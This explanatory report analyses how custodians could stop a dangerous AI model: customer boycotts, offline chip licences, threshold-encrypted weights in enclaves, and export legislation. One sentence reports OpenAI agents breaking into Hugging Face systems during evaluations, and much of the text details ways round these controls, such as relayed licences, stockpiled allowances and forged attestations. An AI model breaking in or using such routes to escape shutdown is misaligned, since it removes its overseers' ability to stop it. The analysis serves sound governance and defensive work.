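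If most customers checked for revocation and stopped using a revoked model, a public chatbot would lose most of its users within a day or two of the custodians refusing to sign. Agents that needed other companies' services to buy goods, move money or publish software would fail wherever those services checked. This would end much of the harm that reaches people through the operator's products. A company that depends on sales might also give in and shut the model down, though this would probably take weeks rather than hours.

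It is doubtful that customers would refuse. Browser makers were reluctant to block even one web page when they could not confirm a certificate's status. A company that has built its product on a model would have to shut that product down, perhaps while competitors kept operating. Many customers would probably look for a reason to fail soft, such as a suspected fault on the custodians' side.

The 47-day rule suggests a way around this. Apple proposed it, Google and Mozilla endorsed it, and most people use a browser made by one of these three companies. The browsers enforce expiry dates by default, so millions of visitors don't have to decide for themselves. A few app stores, payment companies and software platforms might be able to do the same for AI models, on behalf of customers who would never check a licence. These companies also earn money from the traffic, so they would need a reason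 to do it, such as a legal duty.

A dishonest operator could also deceive customers who do check. A licence shows that the custodians have approved a model, but not which model wrote a particular answer. An operator with one approved model and one stopped model could answer requests with the stopped one and attach the other's licence. To detect this, customers would need attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code it is running. Connected services have a harder problem, because an agent that logs in through a person's ordinary account may look like that person.

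Even a perfect boycott would not stop the operator from using the model internally to write software, run experiments or help train a successor. The OpenAI agents that compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were working in internal training and security evaluations, so they had no customers who could have refused them. Hugging Face was in effect a connected service, but a rule about whose credentials to accept would not have kept the agents out, because they broke in.

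Refusal by customers is weakest against a state. A defence ministry that runs a model on its own machines for its own purposes is the model's only customer, so it does not depend on sales and would itself decide whether to refuse.

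## Chips that need a licence from several parties to keep running

An operator needs chips to run a model even if it has no customers, so custodians could stop it by declining to renew a licence that its chips need. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this offline licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Each licence covers a set amount of computing or time. When that runs out, the chip stops, or in a milder version slows down, until it receives another licence. The chip needs no internet connection, because somebody can carry the request out of the building and the licence back on a storage device.

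### Inside Petrie's off-switch

Each chip contains thousands of small circuits that Petrie calls security blocks. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. It also has a counter, its usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. The block performs its task only while the counter is above zero.

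A block raises its allowance in four steps:

1. It generates a random 128-bit number, known as a nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the operator forwards them to the custodians.
3. If the custodians approve, they sign each nonce. The signature is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is part of its circuitry. If the signature is valid and matches the current nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.

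The nonce prevents replay, which means using an old licence again. If the operator saves Monday's licence and presents it on Tuesday, the block will have generated a new nonce and will reject the old licence. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 1 in 10²⁵.

Having many blocks makes the chip harder to tamper with. An attacker might edit the circuits with a focused beam of ions, or use a laser or a voltage pulse to make a block skip its check. To use the chip, the attacker must do this to most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, the attacker must disable all of them, and each attempt succeeds 99% of the time. The chance of unlocking the chip is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would fill only about 0.5% of an Nvidia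 H100, a widely used AI chip.

That calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat each block separately. But identical blocks share any design flaw, and a method of forging the custodians' signature would open all of them at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block in one chip. Some would use other signature schemes, and some would replace the random nonce with a permanent block number and a count of the licences used so far. The counting blocks would record each licence by permanently altering an antifuse, a tiny component that needs a high voltage from outside the block. An operator that cut off this voltage could stop the count and might be able to reuse the same licence.

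Other variants replace the public key with secrets that the block shares with whoever signs the licences. The factory has to program these secrets into the chip, so it could keep a copy, just as a dealer can with a key. Using both kinds of block on a chip limits the damage, since the copied secrets would unlock only the shared-secret blocks.

### Licences for an unidentified chip

The main version of the design is less suited to stopping one particular operator, because a random nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it and the block stores no secret it could use to prove its identity.

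If the custodians stop licensing one operator but continue to license another, the stopped operator can send its nonces to the second, which submits them as its own and passes the licences back. These licences will work because each one matches a nonce that a block in one of the stopped operator's chips is waiting to have signed. The custodians could count the second operator's chips and sign only enough licences to run that many. The second operator would then have to leave one of its own chips idle for every chip it helped to run, but a government that controlled both operators might well accept that loss.

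A better solution is to give each block a permanent number, as in Petrie's counting variant, and have the custodians sign that number with the random nonce. A block would accept only licences containing its own number. The custodians could then refuse to license particular chips, whoever sent the request.

### A 24-hour licence from three of five custodians

Suppose three of the five custodians must sign new licences at noon each day, and each licence covers as many operations as a chip can perform in 24 hours at full speed. At 3 p.m. on Monday, three custodians conclude that the model is dangerous and decide not to sign again. They cannot recall the licences they signed at noon, so the operator has 21 hours left. If such decisions come at random times of day, the operator has 12 hours left on average and at most 24. After that, it can continue only if three corrupted custodians sign.

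A corrupted operator can do a lot of damage in a day, including copying the weights. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection, and the copy can run on any chips that don't need a licence.

The 24-hour limit also holds only if the operator needs all its chips at full speed, because Petrie's blocks count operations rather than hours. At a quarter of full speed, the remaining 21 hours would stretch to three and a half days. Spare chips help the operator even more, because the allowance on an idle chip doesn't fall as long as the power stays on. If the operator had 100,000 licensed chips and the dangerous model needed 10,000, it could run the model on one tenth of its chips at a time, moving to the next tenth when those stopped, for about ten days.

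The custodians could prevent this by licensing only as many chips as the approved work requires, but they would have to know a lot about the operator's business. A counter that also fell while the chip was idle would be more reliable, but the block would need its own clock, and the operator would have a reason to slow that clock down.

An operator could also build up a large allowance before any dispute began, because each valid licence adds to the allowance and Petrie's rules for the counter set no maximum. An operator that drew a full licence every day for 30 days but ran its chips at half load would have saved 15 days of full-speed computing. Building a maximum of one day's allowance into the circuit would prevent this. The counter already resets at power-on, so an operator can't switch off a chip with a full allowance, move it to a secret site and use the allowance there.

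If nonces are random, the custodians cannot sign next week's licences in advance, because the blocks have not generated those nonces yet. In the counting variant, each nonce is predictable, so an operator could persuade the custodians to sign a month of licences at once.

The custodians also have to produce many signatures. A data centre with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks per chip would need 100 million a day, or more than 1,100 a second, with three custodians contributing to each. People cannot review these one by one, so the custodians' servers would have to sign automatically. But if the servers sign until somebody tells them to stop, inaction would keep the model running, and stopping it would require people at three custodians to intervene. To preserve the advantage of a renewal licence, which lapses unless people act, each server should sign only after a named person has approved that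 day's batch.

Petrie's choice of signature also makes joint signing harder. The blocks check ECDSA signatures, which require the signer to divide by a secret random number. Custodians therefore need a more complicated protocol than for Schnorr signatures, which they can produce by adding up their contributions. Alternatively, each block could have all five public keys built in and require three separate signatures. This would show who had signed, but nobody could replace a custodian on existing chips. With one joint key, the custodians can give shares to a new member without changing the chip.

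### What an outage costs

In the earlier example, unreachable custodians caused a daily licence to lapse about three times a year. If each of 100,000 chips earns $2 an hour, a lost day costs $4.8 million, and the expected loss is about $15 million a year, a little under 1% of the data centre's $1.75 billion annual revenue. A large operator could afford this, but a hospital or an air-traffic service that relied on the model might not be able to tolerate losing it for three days a year.

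Power cuts are another problem because they reset every allowance to zero. If the power fails for a minute at 1 p.m. and the custodians sign only at noon, the chips stay off for 23 hours. The custodians would need an emergency procedure, and a dishonest operator could then collect a second licence by reporting a power cut that never happened. The built-in maximum would make that licence useless to a chip whose allowance was still nearly full.

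Petrie recommends licences that last, for example, several days, which is long enough for people to restore communication by satellite or by carrying storage devices. The right length depends on how quickly the model could do serious harm, and the custodians could use shorter licences for more dangerous models.

### FlexHEG

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, FlexHEG, which lets the custodians control what a chip does as well as whether it runs. A second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and can read all data and instructions passing in either direction. Both processors and the chip's memory are inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If somebody tries to open it, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secrets on both processors, including the key the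 device uses to sign claims about its work. The mechanism could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The guarantee processor can either report what the chip is doing or enforce rules, such as requiring a current licence for computations above a certain size. For custodians who want to stop a single model, this is much better than Petrie's off-switch, which stops everything on the chip. If a dangerous model shared a data centre with a hospital's scheduling software, the custodians could stop the model and leave the hospital's software running. They would probably also be more willing to act if a mistaken stop did less damage.

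The processor can only distinguish computations by their technical properties. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip used to search software for weaknesses cannot detect whether the user intends to repair or exploit them. Custodians would still need evidence from outside the chip to decide when a stop was justified.

The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Only a quorum would help against a corrupted operator that owned the chip.

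Software updates can change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installs an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. This interval is adjustable, but if the new interval came in an update, a quorum could not impose it in an emergency until the operator installed that update. An operator that had just updated could keep the old rules for almost three months. The custodians would therefore have to require daily licences in advance, while the operator was still cooperating.

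### Who signs the firmware

The guarantee processor runs firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. Whoever can replace the firmware can remove the licence check.

Suppose a licence requires approval from three of five custodians, but the manufacturer can sign new firmware alone. A corrupted operator can then keep its chips running with only the manufacturer's help or a stolen copy of its signing key. If the manufacturer and each custodian independently have a 10% chance of being corrupted, the chance that corrupted parties can block a justified stop rises from 0.86% to about 10.8%, and raising the custodians' threshold would barely reduce it. A government with power over the manufacturer could also make it sign firmware that bypasses the licence. If owners had to install every update, the manufacturer could also wrongly stop the chips by sending firmware that rejected valid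 licences.

Petrie and colleagues propose that changes to an international set of rules should need signatures from a group of key states or a large majority of participating states. The same requirement would have to cover every update that could affect the licence check, including urgent security repairs. Manufacturers will want to issue these repairs quickly, but an emergency exception would give them back the power to act alone.

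Petrie's off-switch avoids the problem by keeping firmware out of the decision. The public key and the check are part of the circuit, and the programmable parts of the chip only carry messages to and from the blocks. An update therefore can't disable the check or repair a mistake in it. The manufacturer could still build a secret way around the blocks, so Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips to see whether they match it.

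Custodians also need a way to replace one another, since companies go bankrupt and governments change. David Dalrymple, who developed the original FlexHEG concept, required a quorum that could change the quorum. If three of five custodians can replace the other two, three corrupted custodians can make their temporary control permanent. If a change needs four, losing two custodians leaves three who can still sign licences but cannot appoint replacements. Losing a third would stop every chip that depended on the group, and nobody could restart them.

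### Years to deployment and chips already sold

Ansari found no working prototypes of off-switches like Petrie's. Petrie expects the hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and new chips to take even longer to replace old ones. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they say that strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years. The first versions might have to rely on locks, seals and cameras. Both designs need the companies that design the leading chips to cooperate.

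By then the world will have many more chips that need no licence. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and all new chips needed a licence starting three years from now, the unlicensed stock would have grown to about 12 times its present size. Licensed chips would make up half the total computing power ten months after the change and seven-eighths after 30 months, if nobody retired the old ones. But the old chips would still work, and an operator needs only enough of them to run its own model.

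The number of chips an operator needs depends on whether it wants to train a model or run one. O'Gara and colleagues note that developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s to train a frontier system. An operator that already has the weights can run copies of the model on far fewer. Licensing would therefore restrain frontier training more easily than it could stop a determined operator from running an existing model. Petrie and colleagues likewise expect FlexHEG to govern only the most computing-intensive AI development, because motivated actors will always find some chips outside the system.

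Firmware could make licensing available sooner. Petrie earlier proposed an off-switch that uses the security hardware already in chips, and considers this the fastest route. But an attacker might need to defeat only one component, and an operator that expected to resist a stop would have no reason to install the firmware on chips it already owned.

A state can leave the system by making its own chips and running its models on them without the custodians' licence. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theoretic model to estimate when a state would prefer to stay. In the model, an agreement is stable if others would detect a defection early enough to hold the defector's chance of winning the race to 75% or less, if uncontrolled development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance of power. At those limits,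 if losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, the expected value of racing is 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for staying. A state that thought the risk of catastrophe was only 1%, or that victory was worth three times as much as the present balance, would have reason to leave.

### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) that a hardwired off-switch is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states would exploit. The company compares such a chip to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the owner shouldn't be driving. It also points out that its processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

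Some of these objections do not apply to offline licensing. There is no "off" signal for a hacker to send, and Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip for a thief to extract. The check can also be public, whereas Nvidia objects partly to controls that act without the user's knowledge. A licence requirement need not cover the chips in scanners and cars either. High-end data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

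The objection about a single point of failure is much stronger, but it applies to the signing key more than to the chip. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. If the key is split into five shares and any three can sign, a thief needs three shares to license chips, while a saboteur can stop every chip by destroying three. Backup copies make sabotage harder but theft easier. Petrie also recommends separate keys for different batches of chips, which would at least confine either attack to one batch.

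Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, as a historical example. The chip encrypted communications but let the government read them with keys held in escrow. According to Nvidia, researchers found flaws that could have let attackers tamper with the system, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

The comparison is only partly fair, because a stolen Clipper key could expose private messages without the owner's knowledge, whereas a licence key decrypts nothing. If custodians misuse it to stop a chip, the owner notices immediately. The loss of confidence is a better parallel, because a foreign hospital or army may not want chips that a group abroad can refuse to license. Privacy worries could also return. Petrie notes that each request sends about 10 kilobytes out of the data centre, which could alarm an operator that keeps its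 machines disconnected to protect secrets. To address the problem of trust, Petrie and colleagues make FlexHEG open source and give several states a say in the rules. That might reassure governments with a seat in the quorum, but probably not other governments.

Nvidia accepts "find my phone" and remote wiping because they are optional features that the user controls. Custodians need a control that the owner cannot override, so no design that gives them one can satisfy Nvidia's demand that the user remain in control. The disagreement is about whether the danger from corrupted operators justifies the loss of control for all other owners.

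### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress has come close to requiring security features on exported AI chips, though not an off-switch. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate that May, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to mandate location verification on exported chips within 180 days. It would also have required the Secretary to study further measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Secretary could have made suitable measures compulsory, possibly including remote or automatic shutdown.

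The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a statement from the office of Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor. Supporters presented the bill as a measure against smuggling. Committee chairman Brian Mast said exporters needed confidence that their chips would not end up with the Chinese military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

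Opponents of the Chip Security Act questioned its safety and feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location verification could make the chips less secure. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster was talking about tracking, so this is not evidence that Nvidia could easily add a secure licence check.

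A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), moved further from an off-switch. Huizenga offered it in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, and it no longer mentions modifying the functionality of stolen chips. It states that the section does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The section also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. Exporters could comply through inspections, regular declarations that the chips are accounted for, or signals that verify a chip's location.

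This wording does not forbid a kill switch. The Secretary would still have to study possible improvements within two years and could require suitable ones up to two years after completing the study. But the law would not help custodians stop an American operator in the United States, because it would require nothing of chips there. The amendment also lets the Secretary waive the requirements if they would unduly burden US competitiveness and enough foreign chips that don't meet them are available. Such competition would make a kill switch even harder to impose.

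As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other export-control bills to the defence bill, giving the last approval that the leaders of both chambers needed. Congress still had to publish and pass the combined bill.

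Nvidia itself has begun to require some tracking. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Three days later, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the software helps detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company can stop smuggling alone. The monitoring was optional when Nvidia defended it in its 2025 statement, but it is now mandatory for these customers. Location records could help custodians count an operator's chips and notice when some go missing, but the missing chips would keep working.

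## Model weights that stay encrypted until custodians release a key

An operator with enough unlicensed chips can ignore a chip licence, but it cannot run a model whose weights it cannot read. The custodians could therefore encrypt the weights and keep the key. However, a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the operator owns the computer. A secure enclave is meant to solve this by keeping the decrypted weights in memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read.

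*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a reference design of this kind, meant mainly to protect customers' data and developers' weights. A single key server releases the decryption key to an enclave once the enclave has proved which program it is running. If five custodians each held a share of that key instead, they could stop the model by withholding their shares.

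### Start, renewal and refusal

Suppose the key is 7 and the custodians hold the same shares as before: 12, 21, 11, 5 and 3. They must first agree on the program that will run in the enclave. It only needs to load a model, run it and return the answers. It contains no secrets, so all five can read its source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the parties each compile the code and compare the results, since anyone who compiled it alone could add a few lines that leak the weights. Each custodian then keeps a hash of the approved program.

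The operator starts the model at noon on Monday:

1. It copies the encrypted weights to its machine and loads the approved program into the enclave.
2. The enclave generates a new pair of keys. The processor signs an attestation that contains the program's hash and the enclave's new public key.
3. Each custodian checks the processor's signature and compares the hash with its own copy. If it agrees to the start, it encrypts its share with the enclave's public key and sends it.
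4. When three shares have arrived, say 12, 21 and 11, the enclave rebuilds the 7 and decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The operator's software carries these messages but cannot read them. Saving them doesn't help, because the next session will use new keys.

The approved program erases the key and the readable weights after 24 hours unless three custodians extend the session, which lets the model continue without reloading. If a session starts at noon on Monday and the custodians decide at 3 p.m. that the model is dangerous, it keeps running until noon on Tuesday, as it would with a daily chip licence. They could send an urgent order to erase everything sooner, but the operator controls the enclave's connection and could refuse to deliver it. After the session ends, the operator has only the encrypted file, which it cannot open without three shares. The time limit requires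 a clock that the operator can't slow down.

This arrangement has two advantages over licensed chips. It stops one model without interrupting the operator's other work, and it can use existing hardware, since Nvidia's H100 already supports enclaves.

A server that loses power also loses the key, so the custodians would have to release their shares again after each restart. If a deployment had 1,000 servers and each restarted once a month, they would have to do this about 33 times a day. They could instead release their shares to one enclave, which would pass the key to other enclaves that prove they are running the same program. That would save work, but a thief would then need to break into only one of the 1,000 servers.

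The custodians also need to be careful where they keep their shares. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud company can in practice reach any key in its own key service, and that anyone who can edit the access rules can grant themselves the key. If three custodians stored their shares with the same cloud company, that company would have a quorum. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs the key, which would suit custodians who act once a day.

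If an approved program turns out to have a flaw, custodians must remove its hash from their lists. Otherwise an attacker can load the program and exploit the flaw to take the weights. In a three-of-five group, the operator could do this as long as any three custodians still had the hash on their lists.

### What companies already use

The requirement for a second person is the part of this design most clearly in use. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic said that any employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic listed the rule again in its February 2026 Risk Report, and it was still there in August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

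This is a two-of-n threshold in which every custodian works for the operator. It makes theft harder for an engineer acting alone or an intruder with one stolen account, but it would not restrain corrupt leaders, who could instruct two employees to approve each other's requests. Anthropic also says its current protections are not meant to withstand nation-state attackers or "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the rule is, because the August report redacts caveats on six of the ten security controls it lists and does not identify the six.

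The rule also covers access to the weights, not running the model, so Claude can keep answering without a second person's signature.

Companies sell enclaves for AI models, mostly as a privacy feature. Cohere, which develops models for businesses, offers Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the service is meant to prevent both the cloud company and Cohere itself from reading a customer's prompts or the model's responses. Nvidia has announced that customers can run Google's Gemini on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in their own data centres with confidential computing, the industry's term for work done inside enclaves. Nvidia and Google also offer a preview of Blackwell machines in the public cloud that are meant to protect both data and models from whoever runs the infrastructure.

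When Gemini runs in a customer's building, the developer has to worry about a party that owns the machines, much as the custodians do. But these products protect customers' data and developers' property, and do not give a group of outsiders a vote on whether the model runs.

Anthropic is still moving in this direction. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, describes a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and a plan to deploy inference systems (the machines that run finished models) in isolated environments "in the near future". Isolation would make the weights harder to steal, but Anthropic would still control them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch enclave-based services by mid-2027 at about 70%. If they do, most of the machinery for custodians would exist. The remaining step would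 be for the companies to give up sole control of the key, which is much harder to ask of them than better privacy.

*Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security, describes the closest thing to a working example, a prototype for leasing a model to an untrusted borrower. The model runs in an enclave on the borrower's machines, and the lender, who is the only custodian, has an off-switch that the borrower is not supposed to be able to remove. The developers said the prototype was not necessarily deployable, because it ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for this work, and because some attacks on the hardware still had to be addressed.

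### One readable copy

If the operator ever gets the key, by any means, it can decrypt the file it already has and no longer needs the custodians. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key does not help, because the operator can keep the old file.

Digital money is easier to protect than model weights once a key has been released. Wang (2026), in *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths*, proposes a scheme in which custodians each hold one part of what is needed to unlock an asset, and revoke access by destroying a part. Anyone who has already unlocked the asset keeps the underlying secret, so the remedy is to move the asset to a new account that the old secret can't unlock. This remedy doesn't work for model weights, because moving them leaves every earlier copy in place.

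Most weights are readable at first, because developers normally train models outside enclaves. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic proposes that the developer either tighten security during training and destroy the readable weights as soon as it has encrypted them, or train the model inside an enclave. The first option requires trusting the developer, since nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file. The second is more convincing, but the paper leaves its design to others.

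The scheme is therefore weakest when the developer is also the operator, as is usual for the leading AI companies. It makes more sense when a developer hands a model to somebody else. Anthropic could have given the Department of War an encrypted file and kept a share of the key, which would have given the company a technical way to end the deployment. The department would presumably have refused, because it objected to any supplier holding a veto.

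Even a developer that meant to cooperate would have a reason to keep an unencrypted backup. If three of the five custodians lost their shares of the key, no one could ever decrypt a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Any three custodians could also lock the weights permanently by destroying their shares on purpose, which gives them a very strong way to stop the developer, but three corrupted custodians could do the same. A developer that fears this will want the backup even more, and the custodians couldn't stop a developer that had one.

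Limits on outgoing traffic can slow a thief. Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold its several terabytes of model weights. At 100 megabits a second, sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours, which gives the security team time to notice. But the limit can't stop an operator from copying its own model, because the operator can raise it.

Custodians cannot stop anyone from running a model with public weights by withholding a key. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes one such model, GLM 5.3, as being as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. A model's abilities can also spread without its weights, because other developers can train on its answers. Anthropic counts such an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them measurably improves the copying model at coding, cyber-offence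 or biology. An operator could gather that many during a lawful session and have a partial substitute ready before the custodians refused to renew access.

### Enclaves in the operator's own building

The argument so far assumes that the enclave keeps its secrets from someone with physical access to it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that current server enclaves do not. They used second-hand parts costing less than $1,000 to build a device that observes the traffic between a processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves had often argued that physical attacks needed expensive laboratories.

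The memory traffic is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repetitions and use them to infer the data. Chuang and colleagues extracted the keys that the processors' attestations rely on from Intel machines with a fully up-to-date security status. They could then sign false attestations for programs running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's check for confidential computing while running work outside any enclave, and recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

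The false attestation is the worst of these results for the custodians. Suppose the operator prepares one in advance and asks to start the model when nobody suspects anything. The hash is right and the signature is genuine, so three honest custodians encrypt their shares, 12, 21 and 11, with what they take to be the enclave's public key. The operator holds the matching private key, so it can read the shares, compute the 7 and decrypt the weights without corrupting any custodian. A five-of-five threshold would have failed in the same way. The custodians' records would show a normal start, and they might find out only when they refused a renewal and the model kept running.

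Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose participants all keep the same master key in their enclaves. They extracted a private key from one participant's enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. An operator's 1,000 servers would be exposed in the same way if they passed the weight key to one another.

A physical attack on Petrie's licensed chips would gain the attacker less than an attack on an enclave, because the attacker has to defeat the security blocks on each chip to use it. Someone who defeats one enclave has the weights, which will run on any suitable chip in the world.

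SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations for the attack. In its security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD also published an advisory, according to SecurityWeek. Intel indicated that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that a fix requires new hardware.

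Intel's older enclaves for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because their encryption varied with every write. But they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect a terabyte on servers. Custodians of a large model need both the stronger encryption and the larger memory, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining them still requires research.

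*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, explains that the design assumes whoever physically hosts the machine will not attack the hardware. That assumption is probably reasonable for the makers' usual customers, such as a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, but custodians cannot accept it if the host is the operator they may one day have to stop.

Attackers may not even need to open the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a May 2026 attack that used only software to extract a root secret from which the processor derives its attestation key. The attack works on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors, so custodians could at least refuse to release shares to machines that use these processors.

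Since the disclosure, some blockchain projects have begun to check where a processor is, or to accept only individual processors known to be in secure places. Custodians could likewise release their shares only to listed machines in a building guarded by someone other than the operator. The guards could stop the model by cutting the power, and the encryption would still keep the operator from using the weights at another site. If the operator insisted on its own building and guards, the custodians would have to rely on hardware whose makers do not claim it can withstand physical attack.

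### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need for the enclave. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result without decrypting anything. A proposal on an online forum would use it for a kill switch. The developer would train and run the model entirely under encryption, and m of n custodians would have to cooperate to encrypt each question and decrypt each answer. A second technique, which hides the workings of a program while it runs, would keep even the custodians from seeing the complete key. To stop the model, the custodians would destroy enough key shares that no quorum remained.

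If it worked, this would repair the main weaknesses of the enclave design. Even an operator that owned the building and inspected every chip would see only encrypted numbers. There would be no readable copy left over from training and no released key to recall. A refusal would take effect at the next answer, because without a quorum the operator could not read the result. Stolen weights would be useless to the thief for the same reason.

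The guarantee would cover only the weights. Critics of the proposal objected that the people who read the model's answers would be the weakest point. A model could persuade or deceive them, and text the custodians had already decrypted could help train a successor. Critics also thought a physical switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would achieve nearly as much. That seems to overrate the switch, which an operator could rewire and which would do nothing about copies of the weights elsewhere.

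The custodians would also have to take part in all of the model's work. An AI agent that takes 200 actions needs 200 decrypted instructions, and if each took the custodians half a second, the task would take 100 seconds longer. As with chip licences, their servers would have to act automatically. If three of the five went offline, the model would immediately stop answering.

The proposal requires too much computation to be practical for now. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not mature enough for the scale and speed that running AI models requires, which is why their design decrypts the weights. If, for example, encryption made every operation 10,000 times slower, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take more than a day, and a three-month training run would take 2,500 years on the same chips.

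## How groups of key holders have failed in practice

The calculations for a three-of-five group assumed that custodians fail independently. Groups that hold shared keys for real elections, money and internet infrastructure often don't meet that assumption. Three such groups failed without anyone breaking the cryptography. In the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a key was lost. Before the Ronin theft, one company ran too many of the keyholding machines, and in the Bybit theft, signers trusted a false screen.

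### A lost share

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) holds its elections on Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. In 2025, three trustees each held part of the decryption key. The count needed all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or fix the result. When voting ended, two trustees supplied their parts, but the third had irretrievably lost theirs in what the election committee called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", so the votes can never be counted.

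The association voided the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December. It also announced a two-of-three threshold and a written procedure for trustees to follow before and during the vote. One trustee resigned, and the association appointed a replacement.

If each trustee has a 10% chance of losing a key, the new rule, which requires two of the three keys instead of all three, cuts the chance of a failed count from 27% to 2.8%. But it also lets two dishonest trustees read the ballots. If each trustee is as likely to be dishonest as to lose a key, the chance that enough of them are dishonest to do so rises from 0.1% to 2.8%.

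These trustees were running an election for professional cryptographers, so it seems unwise to expect regulators or hosting companies to be more careful. A test decryption before voting opened would have revealed any key that was already missing, in time to issue another. The association could repeat the election, but custodians of a stop key might not be able to start over, because the matching public key could be fixed in the circuits of 100,000 chips.

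### One company with four of the nine keys

The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved currency in and out through a "bridge", which released money after receiving signatures from five of nine validators (machines that approve transactions). The validators acted as custodians, and Sky Mavis ran four of them.

On 23 March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), they had compromised a Sky Mavis employee through targeted phishing and used that access to reach the company's four validators. The fifth signature they needed came from a validator run by Axie DAO, a community organisation. In November 2021, when the Ronin network was overloaded, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December,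 but nobody withdrew the permission, so an intruder inside Sky Mavis could get all five signatures.

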